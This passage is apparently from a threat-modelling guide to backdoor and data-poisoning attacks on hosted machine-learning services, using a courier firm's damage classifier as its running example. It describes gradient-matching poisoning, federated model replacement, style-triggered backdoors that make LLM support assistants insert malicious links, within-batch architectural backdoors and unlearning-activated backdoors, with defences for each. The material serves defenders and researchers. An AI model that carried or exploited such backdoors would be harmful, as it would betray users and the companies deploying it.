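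Geiping and colleagues tested their attack on Google's Cloud AutoML, a hosted service that trained models on customers' uploaded datasets. They crafted the poison on a surrogate model, a ResNet-18, and altered 0.1 per cent of ImageNet, changing each colour value by at most 32. The attacker's label ranked first in one of five runs and in the top five in all of them. Poison crafted on a surrogate can therefore affect a commercial model of unknown design, but five runs with a single target image are too few to estimate how often. The test is also six years old and did not use a trigger.

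*Poison in the Well* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes ShadowPrint, an attack that avoids parameter gradients. The attacker uses a surrogate model to compute the trigger rather than the poisoned samples. He adjusts a faint pattern covering the whole image until the surrogate's last layer represents all images that contain it similarly. The victim's model then has little left to learn, so a few poisoned samples may be enough. In the hardest test, the attacker knew neither the victim's design nor its data and trained his surrogate on a different dataset. The attack succeeded on 85.9 and 91.3 per cent of CIFAR-10 images for two victim designs, and on all images from a larger set.

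The attacker in that test also chose the labels of his samples, and he had to blend the pattern into the entire input image. This is possible for someone who uploads files to a service, but not for someone who can only put a sticker on a parcel. A pattern tuned to one network may also fool unpoisoned networks, so a reader should check the success rate on a clean model before attributing all of it to the backdoor.

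The courier firm should first check whether drivers can upload image files. If the firm's own app takes each picture and sends it directly, a driver can't edit individual pixels without breaking into the app. If drivers can upload files, resizing and compression on arrival might remove some of the faint changes. The firm could test this with a few poisoned images of its own. It shouldn't rely on compression without such a test, because an attacker can simulate the compression too.

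### Routes to the gradients of a hosted model

| Position | Parameter gradients of the hosted model | Power to change the hosted model |
|---|---|---|
| Customer of a prediction API | None, only a surrogate's | None |
| Contributor to a service that fine-tunes a public base model | Exact at the start of fine-tuning | Through samples only |
| Thief with a copy of the weights | Exact until the next update | None without some other access |
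| Insider who can read the weights | Exact, perhaps during training too | Only with write access |
| Customer of a low-level training interface | Exact if the weights are public or downloadable | Own fine-tuned model |
| Client in federated learning | Exact for each version received | The shared model |

If the courier fine-tunes a public model, a driver who finds out which one can download the starting weights and use them to compute gradients. The contributor is the easiest of these attackers to overlook, because he seems to have no access to the model. Fine-tuning usually changes a model less than training from scratch does, so gradients computed from the starting weights should stay useful for longer. In Grosse and colleagues' survey, nearly half of the respondents fine-tuned third-party models.

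Older experiments suggest how much an attacker gains from knowing the victim's base model. Before 2020, several attacks planted their effects without visible triggers or wrong labels, but they worked only if the victim fine-tuned a pre-trained model that the attacker knew. When Souri and colleagues ran one of these, the Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attack, against models trained from scratch, its success rate was 3.5 to 5.0 per cent. Those figures don't apply to a service that starts from a known base model, so they don't show that the attack is harmless there. A provider can make the attacker's work harder by not disclosing its base model, although customers may need to know which model it is for other reasons.

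These results all concern images. Text has no direct equivalent of a faint change to a pixel, because an attacker must replace whole words or characters, which a reader can see. Gradient matching is therefore less clearly a threat to a service that trains on claims emails than to one that trains on photographs.

Stolen weights help an attacker most if the service will train that model further. If the service retrains from scratch, the stolen model is only a surrogate, though probably the best one available, because it has the same architecture and training data. Hawkins's team used read-only permissions to copy a customer's SageMaker model, so a threat model should treat read access to the model file as the ability to compute exact gradients.

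An insider who can also write to the file has little use for gradient matching, because he can edit the weights himself. But editing may have become harder. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* that weight-editing attacks that had worked on earlier models were less effective against recent open ones.

An attacker could also optimise his inputs using the losses that a fine-tuning interface reports, even when the interface returns no gradients.

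### Interfaces that run single training steps

An ordinary fine-tuning service takes a dataset and returns a finished model. Some newer services, such as Tinker from the AI company Thinking Machines, let the customer direct every training step. According to the *Tinker Documentation*, the customer writes the training loop and the company runs the computations. The `forward_backward` command sends samples and a choice of loss to the server, which computes and stores the gradients. The `optim_step` command then updates the model with the stored gradients.

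The documentation is unclear about whether the gradients ever leave the server. Thinking Machines' *TrainingClient* reference page states that `forward_backward` returns "outputs, loss, and gradients", but its *Loss Functions* page lists only the total loss and the log-probabilities the model gave to the tokens in the sample. Making the call from a test account would show what it returns.

Customers can also supply their own loss without sending any code to the server. As Thinking Machines' *Custom Loss Functions* explains, the server first returns the log-probabilities ℓ₁, ℓ₂ and so on. The customer's computer calculates the loss L and how it changes with each of them. The server then completes the calculation by the chain rule:

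∂L/∂θ = Σ (∂L/∂ℓᵢ) × (∂ℓᵢ/∂θ)

where θ stands for the weights that the service is training. If the loss is the square of a single log-probability of −2, for example, the customer sends back 2 × (−2) = −4, and the server multiplies that by the gradient of the log-probability. The customer chooses the first factor in each product and the samples that determine the second. This gives him a lot of influence over the update, although he can't submit an arbitrary list of weight changes. Because the loss code stays on his own computer, it can't interfere with another customer's training in the way that a malicious shared library could.

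For Tinker, it hardly matters whether the server returns gradients. The base models are open-weight models such as Qwen and Llama, and customers can download the weights they have trained. Tinker uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves each original weight matrix W alone and trains two narrow matrices, B and A, whose product is added to it:

W′ = W + BA

If W is 4,096 by 4,096, then at Tinker's default rank of 32, B and A together have 262,144 entries, compared with 16.8 million in W. A customer who has the public W and downloads B and A has the whole model and can compute any gradient on his own hardware. Tinker therefore gives him no information he couldn't get himself, though it saves him the cost of the hardware, which is substantial for a model such as Qwen3-235B-A22B.

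On a closed model, gradients returned through the same interface would reveal information about the secret weights that the customer couldn't compute himself, and might help him poison other models tuned from the same base. Reviewers should check this again whenever a provider adds a model, because other companies have adopted similar interfaces. Fireworks AI documents the same pair of commands, including the version with a custom loss. Together AI's *API Reference* describes a training server with equivalent operations that can train either an adapter (the small set of extra weights that LoRA produces) or the full weights.

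An automated agent may give these commands instead of a person. *Pioneer Agent* (Atreja, White et al., 2026) describes a language model that collects a deployed model's errors, builds training data from them and retrains that model through Tinker. Whoever controls the agent's account has access to the gradient interface, but an end user whose queries enter the loop still contributes only data.

### Why queries are a poor substitute

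The most direct way to estimate an input gradient from confidence scores is central differences. The attacker raises one colour value slightly and queries the model, then lowers it by the same amount and queries again. Dividing the difference between the scores by the distance between the two values gives one entry of the gradient. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so a full gradient takes

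2 × 150,528 = 301,056 queries.

About 301,000 queries would cost about $301 at a tenth of a cent each and take more than eight hours at ten queries a second. The result is valid for only one image, and only until the attacker changes that image.

Some estimators need fewer queries because they change many pixels at once, but they are less accurate. The attacker queries the model with a random pattern added to the image, then with the same pattern subtracted from the original. He compares the two scores to estimate how the score changes along that pattern, and averages the results over several patterns. If d is the number of values and k the number of independent random patterns, the cosine between the estimate and the true gradient is typically about √(k ÷ (k + d)). The cosine is 0.018 with 50 patterns, or 100 queries, and reaching 0.5 takes about 50,000 patterns.

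A poor gradient estimate can still be useful, because many small improvements add up. The attacker can also give up fine detail by changing the image in blocks of 8 by 8 pixels. This leaves only 2,352 values to test, which takes 4,704 queries with central differences. The result may be good enough for an adversarial example or for refining a trigger.

None of these methods yields a parameter gradient, so the attacker can't run gradient matching on the hosted model, even with a perfect input gradient. He can, however, train a surrogate on the hosted model's answers to his queries, as in the extraction attacks that Zhao and colleagues surveyed, and compute parameter gradients on the surrogate. He then faces the same transfer losses as any other attacker with a surrogate.

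Query limits and rounded confidence scores make gradients harder to estimate, so they belong in a threat model for adversarial examples. They protect much less against a contributor who downloaded a surrogate model and never queries the service.

### Submitting updates to a shared model

Suppose that the courier has 100 depots and uses federated learning. Instead of collecting their photographs, it asks each depot to train a copy of the shared classifier on its own computer and return the result. The server combines the results by federated averaging. If G is the current shared model and Lᵢ is the version that depot i returns, the new model is

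G_new = G + (η ÷ n) × Σ (Lᵢ − G)

where n is the number of depots and η is the server's step size. (Many systems also give more weight to clients with more data.) Each client receives G, so a malicious one can compute exact gradients of the shared model as well as submit updates to it.

Averaging reduces the effect of any single update. Suppose η is 1 and a dishonest depot manager has trained a backdoored version X, which differs from G by a vector of length 1. If the honest updates roughly cancel out, as they tend to once the model has nearly finished learning, submitting X moves the shared model by 1 ÷ 100, or 0.01, which is probably too little to plant the backdoor.

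Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2020), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, solved this by multiplying the difference before submitting it:

L_malicious = G + (n ÷ η) × (X − G)

With 100 depots, the manager submits an update of length 100. The averaging divides it by 100, and the shared model becomes X in a single round. Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues call this model replacement. In their word-prediction task with about 80,000 participants, eight attackers who could submit their own updates were enough to reach 50 per cent accuracy on the backdoor. Attackers who could only poison their data needed 400 participants, about fifty times as many.

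Such an update is easy to spot because it is so large. Norm clipping shortens any update longer than a limit C:

update × min(1, C ÷ length of update)

If honest updates have lengths between 1 and 2, the server can set C to 2 without changing them. The manager's update shrinks from 100 to 2, so it moves the shared model by 0.02 instead of 1. He would need 50 rounds to move it the full distance of 1, assuming the other depots' training didn't pull the model back. If ten managers colluded, they would need five rounds.

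Clipping therefore slows an attacker down without excluding him, and it has to happen where he can't interfere with it. Some federated systems encrypt the updates so that the server sees only their sum, which protects the clients' privacy but prevents the server from measuring any single update. If clients clip their own updates instead, a malicious client can skip that step, so the system needs a cryptographic proof that each update is within the clipping limit.

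A similar idea can defend against gradient matching in ordinary training. Differentially private training clips each sample's gradient and adds random noise, so that no sample has much influence. Souri and colleagues found that this defence cut their attack's success rate on CIFAR-10 from 85.3 to 13.1 per cent, but clean accuracy fell from about 92 to 70 per cent, a loss few owners would accept.

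### Production conditions

Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021), in *Back to the Drawing Board*, argued that research on federated learning had assumed far more malicious clients than an attacker could control in a real deployment. They found that federated learning was highly robust under production conditions, even with simple, low-overhead defences. They tested untargeted poisoning, which lowers accuracy in general, so their result doesn't show that backdoors would fail. A backdoor needs to change the model's behaviour only on triggered inputs, and honest clients may never see those inputs and so never correct the behaviour.

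Their point about numbers still applies to backdoors. Suppose a phone maker trains a keyboard model on a million phones and picks 100 at random for each round. If an attacker controls 100 of the phones (0.01 per cent), one of them takes part every hundred rounds on average, which gives the attacker about ten updates in 1,000 rounds. With the same clipping limit as before, these move the model by at most 10 × 0.02, or 0.2, and each is followed by about a hundred rounds of honest training that can undo its effect.

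One dishonest manager among the courier's 100 depots controls 1 per cent of the clients and takes part in every round. So evidence from systems with millions of phones shouldn't reassure a small group of organisations that train a model together.

Later work has made backdoors last longer between the attacker's appearances. In *Neurotoxin*, Zhang, Panda and colleagues (2022) had the attacker mainly change weights that honest updates barely alter, and found that this could double how long a backdoor lasted. In the phone example, the attacker would still start from a very small total. Longer-lasting changes matter less in a small consortium, where the attacker returns every round and can keep renewing them.

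A threat model for a federated service should specify the number of clients, how many take part in each round, what share an attacker could control, and who enforces the clipping. The statement "the attacker submits malicious gradients" applies to both the keyboard and the depots, but their risks are very different.

### Whether updates reach other customers

Most cloud customers who can influence training steps don't share a model with anyone. On Tinker, for example, each training client corresponds to one fine-tuned model. A malicious customer who trains a backdoor into that model changes only his own adapter, and the provider's base model stays the same for everyone else. On a service like this, being able to submit updates doesn't by itself threaten other customers.

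A backdoor in the adapter still threatens anyone who later uses it. The customer may be a reseller whose clients send their emails or photographs to the model, or he may publish the adapter. Li and colleagues treat publishing as a separate kind of access, in which the attacker uploads a backdoored adapter to a sharing platform and other people download it and merge it into their own models. Tinker lets customers download their trained weights, so a backdoor can leave the service in those weights even if the provider isolates its accounts perfectly.

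Customers may also share checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) within the service. A mirrored copy of Thinking Machines' *TrainingClient* lists an optional access token for loading a checkpoint from a different account. A customer who continues training from a colleague's checkpoint inherits whatever the colleague put in it. The token makes this a deliberate choice, so the threat model depends on whose checkpoints the customer accepts.

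A provider could also create a route later without changing the interface, for example by training its next base model on customers' data or by merging popular adapters into it. Customers can look for this possibility in the contract or data policy, since a technical test only covers the present. To run such a test, the courier could open two accounts, teach the model in the first to answer a meaningless code word with a fixed harmless phrase, and then send the code word to the model in the second. If the phrase comes back, the accounts aren't separate; otherwise, they probably are for now.

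### Changing weights through memory faults

An attacker may also be able to alter weights without permission to submit updates. Repeatedly reading certain rows of a memory chip can flip bits in neighbouring rows, a fault known as Rowhammer. In *TBT*, Rakin, He and Fan (2020) calculated which bits to flip to plant a backdoor in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. Flipping 84 bits, out of 88 million in the model's weights, made it assign 92 per cent of triggered images to the target class.

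To do this in a cloud service, the attacker would have to know the weights well enough to choose the bits, run his own program on the same physical machine as the victim's model, and get the right weights into memory cells that he can flip. Error-correcting memory makes this harder still. In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) flipped bits in the memory of an Nvidia graphics card, the kind of hardware that runs most large models, and used the flips to ruin a model's accuracy. Planting a backdoor takes much more precision than ruining a model. A provider that gives each customer a whole machine can leave this attack out of its threat model. A provider that lets customers share graphics cards, when their models are built on public base models, should check whether error correction is switched on.

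## Trace how a triggered input reaches the model

However the driver planted his backdoor, it is useless to him until a photograph of a torn parcel with a sticker reaches the model. Published attack success rates usually start from that point, because the researchers add the trigger to a file and feed the file to the model themselves. A real attack has more steps, and a rough estimate multiplies them:

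chance that an attempt works = chance that the trigger gets into the input × chance that it survives preprocessing × attack success rate × chance that someone acts on the answer

Suppose the sticker is visible in 70 per cent of the clerks' photographs and still recognisable in 90 per cent of those after the service shrinks them. If the backdoor then works 95 per cent of the time and clerks accept the model's answer 90 per cent of the time, the driver succeeds with about 54 per cent of his parcels. The first two percentages depend on how he delivers the trigger.

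### The attacker submits the input

In the simplest case, the attacker has an account and sends the triggered input himself. *Dynamic Backdoor Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Salem, Wen and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of someone who gets past an authentication system by adding the trigger to an image, digitally or as a printout. This harms whoever relies on the model's answer, such as the owner of the account he breaks into. The attacker needs to know the trigger and how to submit an image, but nothing about the model's weights.

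If an attacker uses the same trigger every time, a defender who captures one triggered input may be able to end the attack. Salem and colleagues point out that the defender could cut the trigger out of that input, add it to other images and retrain the model on them. They therefore trained models to respond to many patterns in many positions. These backdoors worked almost every time, and accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images was about 92 per cent, compared with 92.4 per cent for a model without a backdoor.

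Someone who submits files can use triggers too faint for a camera to pick up, but preprocessing may destroy them. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *BDFirewall* on CIFAR-10 by adding light noise to each triggered image and then removing the noise with a diffusion model, an image generator that works by removing noise step by step.

| Trigger | Attack success, untreated | Attack success after noise and denoising |
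|---|---|---|
| Small patch (BadNets) | 95.03% | 95.03% |
| Logo (TrojanNN) | 100.00% | 99.95% |
| Faint picture blended over the whole image | 99.92% | 53.14% |
| Slightly reduced range of colours (BPP) | 99.77% | 1.02% |
| Slight warping of the image (WaNet) | 89.71% | 1.35% |

The two least visible triggers almost stopped working, while the patch and the logo were unaffected. Resizing and compression might have a similar effect, but a provider would have to test them on its own service.

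### A victim sends the trigger unknowingly

If the trigger is something people already write or photograph, such as the director's name in Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's film-review model, the attacker doesn't have to send anything. The attack harms the person who sends the input or the subject of the input. The attacker has to know what his victims are likely to send and benefit without seeing the answers. For example, a rival who wants the courier's model to reject a retailer's damage claims could use that retailer's logo as the trigger.

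Ordinary preprocessing won't remove a trigger like this, because the service needs the logo or the name to do its job. But the attacker can't choose when the backdoor acts. A trigger that appears in hundreds of inputs a week produces hundreds of wrong answers, and someone may notice that they all concern the same retailer.

### The trigger is in front of a camera

The driver's sticker reaches the model in a photograph that a clerk takes, so the driver has to know which parcels the clerks will photograph and roughly from what angle. Distance, glare, blur or a thumb over the corner of the parcel can obscure the sticker before any software processes the image. The courier bears the loss, and the clerk who took the picture may get the blame.

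There is less evidence on physical triggers than on digital ones. Gu and colleagues tested a real Post-it note on a stop sign using a single photograph. A reviewer who wants a better estimate could put a meaningless sticker on fifty parcels, let the clerks photograph them as usual, and count how many of the processed images still show it clearly. This would measure the first two factors in the formula without a backdoored model.

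### Text that an assistant reads later

An attacker can also leave text where the model will read it in the course of its work. This is one kind of pre-staged input, meaning data that someone places in a service before the attack. (In the other kind, the attacker supplies training samples and later withdraws them.)

Wei, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against LLMs Based on Natural Style Triggers*, follow such an attack from planting to delivery. The attacker publishes a language model with a backdoor, either in a small set of extra weights or in a system prompt hidden from the buyer. A company builds an assistant on the model to handle emails and support tickets. The attacker doesn't know which company will do this or what its tickets look like. He later sends an ordinary-looking message with some text in a particular style, such as the Bible's, and the assistant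 adds a line to its summary or draft reply telling readers to visit a website.

The trigger is the message's style, so the message contains no odd code word or instructions to the model, and a filter that looks for prompt injection would find nothing. To make the poisoned samples, a second language model rewrote ordinary text in each of six styles: Biblical, poetic, Shakespearean, informal, legal and step-by-step.

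Wei and colleagues fine-tuned four models on 500 general instructions with a poisoning rate of 20 per cent, then tested them on 200 customer support tickets that were not in the training data. The table shows how often the malicious line appeared in replies to triggered and ordinary tickets.

| Model | Biblical style: triggered | Biblical style: ordinary | Legal style: triggered | Legal style: ordinary |
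|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral (7 billion parameters) | 100% | 1.0% | 88.0% | 11.0% |
| LLaMA-3.1 (8 billion) | 100% | 2.5% | 90.0% | 73.5% |
| Phi-4 (14 billion) | 97.0% | 1.5% | 97.5% | 13.0% |
| DeepSeek-14B | 99.0% | 1.5% | 94.5% | 16.5% |

The Biblical trigger worked well on all four models. The legal one often fired when it shouldn't have, probably because support tickets already sound rather formal. On LLaMA-3.1, its false alarm rate was 13 per cent on general instructions and 73.5 per cent on tickets. So an attacker who doesn't know where his model will be used risks choosing a trigger that gives him away. Even a 1 per cent rate would put the link in ten replies a day at a company that answers 1,000 ordinary tickets daily.

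These success rates required control over the loss as well as the data. In a long reply, the malicious line accounts for only a few of the words that training tries to reproduce, so an ordinary loss may hardly teach it. Wei and colleagues used

L = L_ordinary + λ_f × L_force + λ_s × L_suppress

where L_force falls as the line becomes more likely after a triggered input, L_suppress falls as it becomes less likely after a clean one, and the λs set the strength of each term. In tests on general instructions with LLaMA-3.1, the extra terms raised the success rate of the Shakespearean trigger from 11 to 94 per cent and that of the step-by-step trigger from 1.5 to 94 per cent. A contributor who can only supply samples can't add these terms. He might still succeed against some models, since the Biblical trigger reached 91.5 per cent on Mistral without them.

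Like the dishonest reseller's method, the version with a hidden system prompt needs no training. With the Biblical trigger, it succeeded on 90 per cent of tickets with GPT-4, 89.5 per cent with GPT-3.5 and 31.5 per cent with Phi-4. Wei and colleagues conclude that models that understand text better are easier to attack this way. That is plausible, because the model has to recognise the style from a description and a few examples, but three models are a small sample and both GPT models are several generations old.

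The experiments stop at the generated reply, which would normally go back to the attacker who sent the email. To harm anyone else, the line has to reach them. Wei and colleagues suggest that staff might adopt it or that the company might store the reply as a template or in its knowledge base, but they didn't measure how often either would happen. A company could prevent this by blocking links to unfamiliar websites in everything the assistant writes, but that wouldn't help if the planted behaviour were a wrong decision, such as paying a claim.

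The tests also didn't include preprocessing. If the company translated incoming mail or summarised it with another model before the assistant read it, the style might well disappear.

### Document stores and agent memory

Many assistants search a store of documents and add the most relevant passages to the user's question. An attacker who can get a document into the store can deliver a trigger to the model when someone asks about the document's subject. The person harmed is an employee or customer who never dealt with the attacker. The attacker has to guess what people will ask and write a passage that ranks high enough for the search to select it.

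Such stores usually split documents into short passages, so the trigger must be in the same passage as the text that matches the question. Converting the file to plain text would also remove a trigger that depended on layout or fonts.

An agent's memory is harder to reach reliably. Some automated assistants save notes from one session and load them in the next. If the agent summarises a conversation before saving it, a Biblical tone or a meaningless string will probably be lost. A customer's name or a reference number is more likely to survive, because the agent has a reason to keep it exactly. The same is true of file paths, which makes the trigger that Hu and colleagues planted in their agents worrying. Agents encounter paths constantly and have to copy them exactly.

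A customer doesn't need a backdoored model to find out what text reaches the model. The courier could put a harmless, distinctive sentence into a test email, a stored document and a conversation with its agent, then check the logs to see what text the model receives. On some hosted services the customer can't see that text, so it has to ask the provider or assume that the whole sentence gets through.

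### What a backdoor adds to free queries

An attacker with unlimited queries to a model may not need a backdoor, because he can make adversarial examples instead. Grosse and colleagues' survey suggests that far more outsiders can query a model than can reach its training data, so a threat model should explain what advantage a backdoor would offer over adversarial examples.

A backdoor may not be much more reliable than an adversarial example if the attacker can test examples on the live service first, because he can discard the ones that fail. If he gets only one attempt, or can't send the final input himself, a backdoor with a 95 per cent success rate is much more dependable.

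Adversarial examples usually cost more per input than backdoor triggers. By the earlier estimate, a coarse gradient for one photograph takes 4,704 queries. An attack that needs ten such steps would take about 47,000 queries, or $47 at a tenth of a cent each. Altering 100 photographs would cost about $4,700. More efficient methods need fewer queries, and an attacker who crafts the change on a surrogate model may need none. Once a backdoor is in place, the attacker only has to add the trigger to each input. But the attacker has to pay to plant the backdoor first, and may not find out until later whether it worked.

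Repeated queries can also expose an attacker, because the search sends many near-copies of one image. A defence called Blacklight looks for clusters of these near-copies in the query history. An attacker with a backdoor doesn't need the search and can send each image once.

Being able to reuse a trigger is a less clear advantage of the backdoor, since a single perturbation can sometimes fool a clean model on most pictures. But such perturbations normally cover the whole image, and retraining the model may weaken them. The driver needs something he can stick on a parcel before he knows how the clerk will photograph it. With a backdoor, he can choose in advance both that object and what the model does when it appears.

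Protecting the training data won't stop an attacker who can submit any file, test it freely and get what he wants from the result for his own input. A backdoor matters more when someone else creates the input, when the attacker gets only one chance, or when he wants a particular complex behaviour, such as adding a chosen link to an otherwise helpful reply.

### A claimed backdoor in an untouched classifier

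Cerreta and Costa (2026), in *Everyone's a little bit racist*, claim to have found a backdoor attack that requires only queries. Their tool, BADaaS, puts a wrapper around somebody else's image classifier. The wrapper lays a mask over each picture to change the brightness, colour or shape of certain regions, then sends the result to the classifier and gives the answer a new meaning.

They first turned a classifier for handwritten digits into one that tells the letter A from the letter B. The wrapper treated the answer "4" as A and "8" as B. To find a mask, a genetic algorithm tried 32 candidates at a time, kept those that separated the letters best, and combined and altered them to make the next generation. With the best mask it found, the classifier correctly identified 96.45 per cent of 2,000 test letters.

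They then attacked FalconsAI, a classifier that flags pornographic or violent images, and used it to sort faces by demographic group. Each test had two equally common groups, so guessing would give 50 per cent accuracy. In three runs per test, the wrapper reached 73, 84 and 86 per cent for black or white faces, but only 64 to 66 per cent for sex and for age above or below 25. Combining the three masks by a weighted vote raised the best results by one to three points.

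Producing one mask took up to about 25.6 million queries (32 masks × 800 images × 1,000 generations). The queries took about five hours on the researchers' own computer. Through a paid interface at a tenth of a cent per query and ten queries a second, they would cost $25,600 and take a month. After that, each new face needs a single query.

The attack is also less purely black-box than claimed. The search scores masks by the classifier's confidence, so the attack would be harder against a service that returned only labels. The tool chooses which regions to alter using saliency maps, which show how much each pixel affects the classifier's output. It computes them with a 2014 method that normally requires the input gradient. An outsider would have to estimate that gradient or do without the maps.

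This attack is better described as adversarial reprogramming, an older term for making a model do a different task through altered inputs. It isn't a backdoor by the definition used here, because nobody planted it. Cerreta and Costa write that their tool doesn't implant a backdoor, and argue that it activates a secondary function the model already has. The mask acts as a trigger, and the result resembles the hidden second task in Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's face counter, but in that case the attacker had trained the task into the model. In Cerreta and Costa's attack, a copy of the model trained from scratch on the same trustworthy data could be just as easy to exploit, so no check on the training data or the weights would find anything wrong.

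The practical threat is limited too. The wrapper doesn't affect other users, and the attacker needs thousands of labeled faces to find a mask. He could use those faces to train his own classifier, which would probably be cheaper and might be more accurate. Using someone else's model gives him free computing, if the queries are free, and lets him shift blame to someone else.

A provider that worries about this misuse should limit queries, since protecting its training data won't help. Small changes to the input won't help much either. Shifting, blurring, compressing or brightening the masked images lowered accuracy by at most 2.1 points. Cerreta and Costa expect monitoring or rationing queries to make the misuse harder, but they didn't test this.

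### Backdoors that cross between users in a batch

The next attack does use a planted backdoor, and it affects users who never send a trigger. Providers often batch requests from several users, run them through the model together and then return each user's own answer. *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation* (Küchler, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) shows how a backdoored model can mix up those answers.

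The attacker must be able to add operations to the model's architecture before deployment. He could be an insider, a dishonest host, or someone who converts a popular model to another file format and uploads it to a public site. After deployment, he needs an ordinary account to send a request containing the trigger. He doesn't need access to the training data, and retraining the weights might not remove the added operations.

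The added operations check the start of each prompt for a short command. If they find it, they copy data from one user's place in the batch to another's. Küchler and colleagues describe three versions:

- "Set" sends the attacker's output to the victim.
- "Get" sends the victim's output to the attacker.
- "Steer" pushes the model's internal calculations in a chosen direction, for instance towards refusing the victim's request.

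They ran no experiments on set and get, which they say work every time by definition because they only copy memory. Neither version reveals what the victim typed, but steering can reveal it indirectly by making the model repeat the question in its answer.

Steering is less certain to work, so the researchers tested it on three language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, inserting the change at seven different places in each. At the best place, the models repeated the user's question in 88 to 100 per cent of cases. Steering could also make all three models refuse every request, while without it they refused 0, 11 and 29 per cent. At a badly chosen place, one model repeated the question only 7 per cent of the time, about the same as without the attack. An attacker can first try all seven places on his own copy of the model, so the figures for the best place are the relevant ones.

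The attacker can eavesdrop on strangers but would have trouble spying on a particular company, because the server decides which requests share a batch. The demonstration also relied on a trigger command at the very start of the prompt. A service that puts its own instructions before every user's text might break this version, though an attacker who knew about the instructions could design the backdoor to look for the trigger elsewhere in the prompt.

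### Proving that a batch keeps users apart

Küchler and colleagues also built a checker that analyses a model file before deployment. It gives each user in an imaginary batch a number and traces which users can influence each value in the calculation. It stores only the lowest and highest number for each value. A value that depends on user 3 alone has the label (3, 3), and one that depends on user 5 alone has (5, 5). Adding the two gives

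(min(3, 5), max(3, 5)) = (3, 5)

and the unequal numbers show that the value mixes data from different users. The model passes if every part of user 3's answer has the label (3, 3), and likewise for everyone else. A get attack fails the check because it brings another user's number into the attacker's answer.

Küchler and colleagues ran the checker on 1,680 model files from Hugging Face. It proved that 361 were safe and found leaks in 269. The leaks were accidental and came from compressing numbers using the smallest and largest values in the whole batch, which lets one user's data slightly change how another's is rounded. The researchers think this would be hard to exploit. The other 1,050 files received neither verdict, in many cases presumably because they lacked fixed input sizes or contained an operation the checker has no rule for.

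Each proof covers only one set of input sizes, so a provider would have to check every version it runs. No model took more than 30 minutes to check. The check doesn't cover leaks through timing or faults in the server's batching software.

The checker needs the model file, so a customer of a closed service can't run it, but can ask whether the provider has run it and whether requests from different customers share a batch. A private deployment keeps other customers' requests out of the batches, but requests from the courier's own clerks would still share them. If those batches included emails from outsiders, one of the emails could carry a trigger.

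### Filtering inputs without seeing the model

A customer who can't inspect the model can still clean inputs before sending them. Li and colleagues designed BDFirewall for a customer who has only the inputs and a small clean dataset of similar images, and they assume the attacker had full control of training. BDFirewall doesn't query the model, so it adds nothing to the customer's bill.

The filter has three stages. First, a network looks for a region that doesn't belong with its surroundings, removes it and paints in what was probably underneath. A second network then estimates any faint pattern spread across the whole image and subtracts it. Finally, the filter adds light noise and removes it, as in the test described earlier. The customer trains the two networks on clean images with many made-up triggers added, so the customer doesn't need to know the real trigger.

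Adding the noise before the patch detector runs blurs the edges that the detector relies on, and raises the success rate of the BadNets patch after filtering from about 2 per cent to between 25 and 28 per cent.

Li and colleagues tested the filter against 11 published attacks on CIFAR-10. It reduced attack success rates from between 90 and 100 per cent to between 0.9 and 4.4 per cent, but also lowered clean accuracy by 1.9 to 7.8 points. With the BadNets patch, clean accuracy fell from 91.33 to 87.13 per cent, or 42 extra mistakes per 1,000 ordinary pictures. If one picture in 10,000 contains a trigger, the customer accepts about 420 extra mistakes for each attack the filter can stop. That may be worthwhile for a door lock but probably isn't for sorting holiday photographs.

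Training the filter on a different dataset from the one it had to protect lowered clean accuracy by another 5.3 points on average. The success rate of one attack, which adds a faint wave pattern, rose from 2.0 to 8.4 per cent. Filtering took 0.12 seconds for a single image, or 0.81 seconds for a batch of 128. The attacks in these tests all predate the filter, so the results don't show how well it would work against a trigger designed to get past it.

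The filter might also remove real damage from the courier's photographs, such as a tear in a parcel, because its first stage removes whatever looks out of place. The courier would have to train the filter on photographs of damaged parcels and check that the damage is still visible after filtering. It could also send both the original and the filtered photograph to the model and have a clerk look at any parcel for which the answers differ. This doubles the number of queries, but the courier doesn't have to rely on the filtered photograph alone.

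Text filters do worse against natural triggers. In Wei and colleagues' tests, ONION, which looks for words that don't fit their sentence, caught 78.5 to 83 per cent of messages with a rare word as the trigger, but none with the Biblical style. A filter based on perplexity would also fail, because several styles made the text more predictable than the originals. On general instructions, text in the step-by-step style had an average perplexity of 10.75, compared with 19.12 for clean text.

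A trusted model could rewrite each message in plain language, which might remove a trigger based on writing style but could also change a date or an amount in a claim. Rewriting wouldn't remove a trigger that is part of the message's meaning, such as a company's name.

BDFirewall has the same weakness with images. It failed against a backdoor that responds to green cars, because the colour is part of the car and doesn't look out of place. Li and colleagues consider such attacks a narrow class, since the attacker needs suitable pictures to poison. The driver could easily get such pictures. If he used a retailer's standard green tape as the trigger instead of an orange sticker, the filter would probably treat the tape as part of the parcel.

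## Check whether deleting earlier samples can switch a backdoor on

The thieving driver could also plant a backdoor that stays off until he needs it. As before, he uploads photographs of torn parcels with orange stickers, marked "intact". He then adds more photographs of the same kind, called camouflage samples, which he correctly marks "damaged". While the training set contains both, their effects on the model conflict, and it mostly ignores the sticker. Months later, he asks the firm to delete the camouflage samples. Once the model no longer reflects them, the sticker starts to make it label torn parcels "intact".

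### How a provider removes a sample's influence

Deleting a stored photograph doesn't change a model that has already learned from it. The provider has to change the model's weights to remove the photograph's influence, either exactly or approximately.

Exact unlearning retrains the model without the deleted samples, so the provider has to keep all the other training data and repeat the full training run each time. SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training) reduces the amount of retraining by splitting the data into shards and training a separate sub-model on each, then combining the sub-models' answers by vote. If the courier splits 40,000 photographs into five shards, deleting one photograph means retraining one sub-model on about 8,000 photographs. The provider also divides each shard into slices, adds them to the sub-model's training in order and saves a copy before each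 new slice, so retraining can start from the last copy made before the deleted photograph was used. SISA therefore requires the provider to keep the data, the saved copies and a record of where each sample went.

Approximate unlearning corrects the existing weights. A first-order method replaces each deleted sample with an altered version and moves the weights by the difference between their parameter gradients:

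θ_new = θ − η × (Σ∇ℓ(replacement) − Σ∇ℓ(deleted sample))

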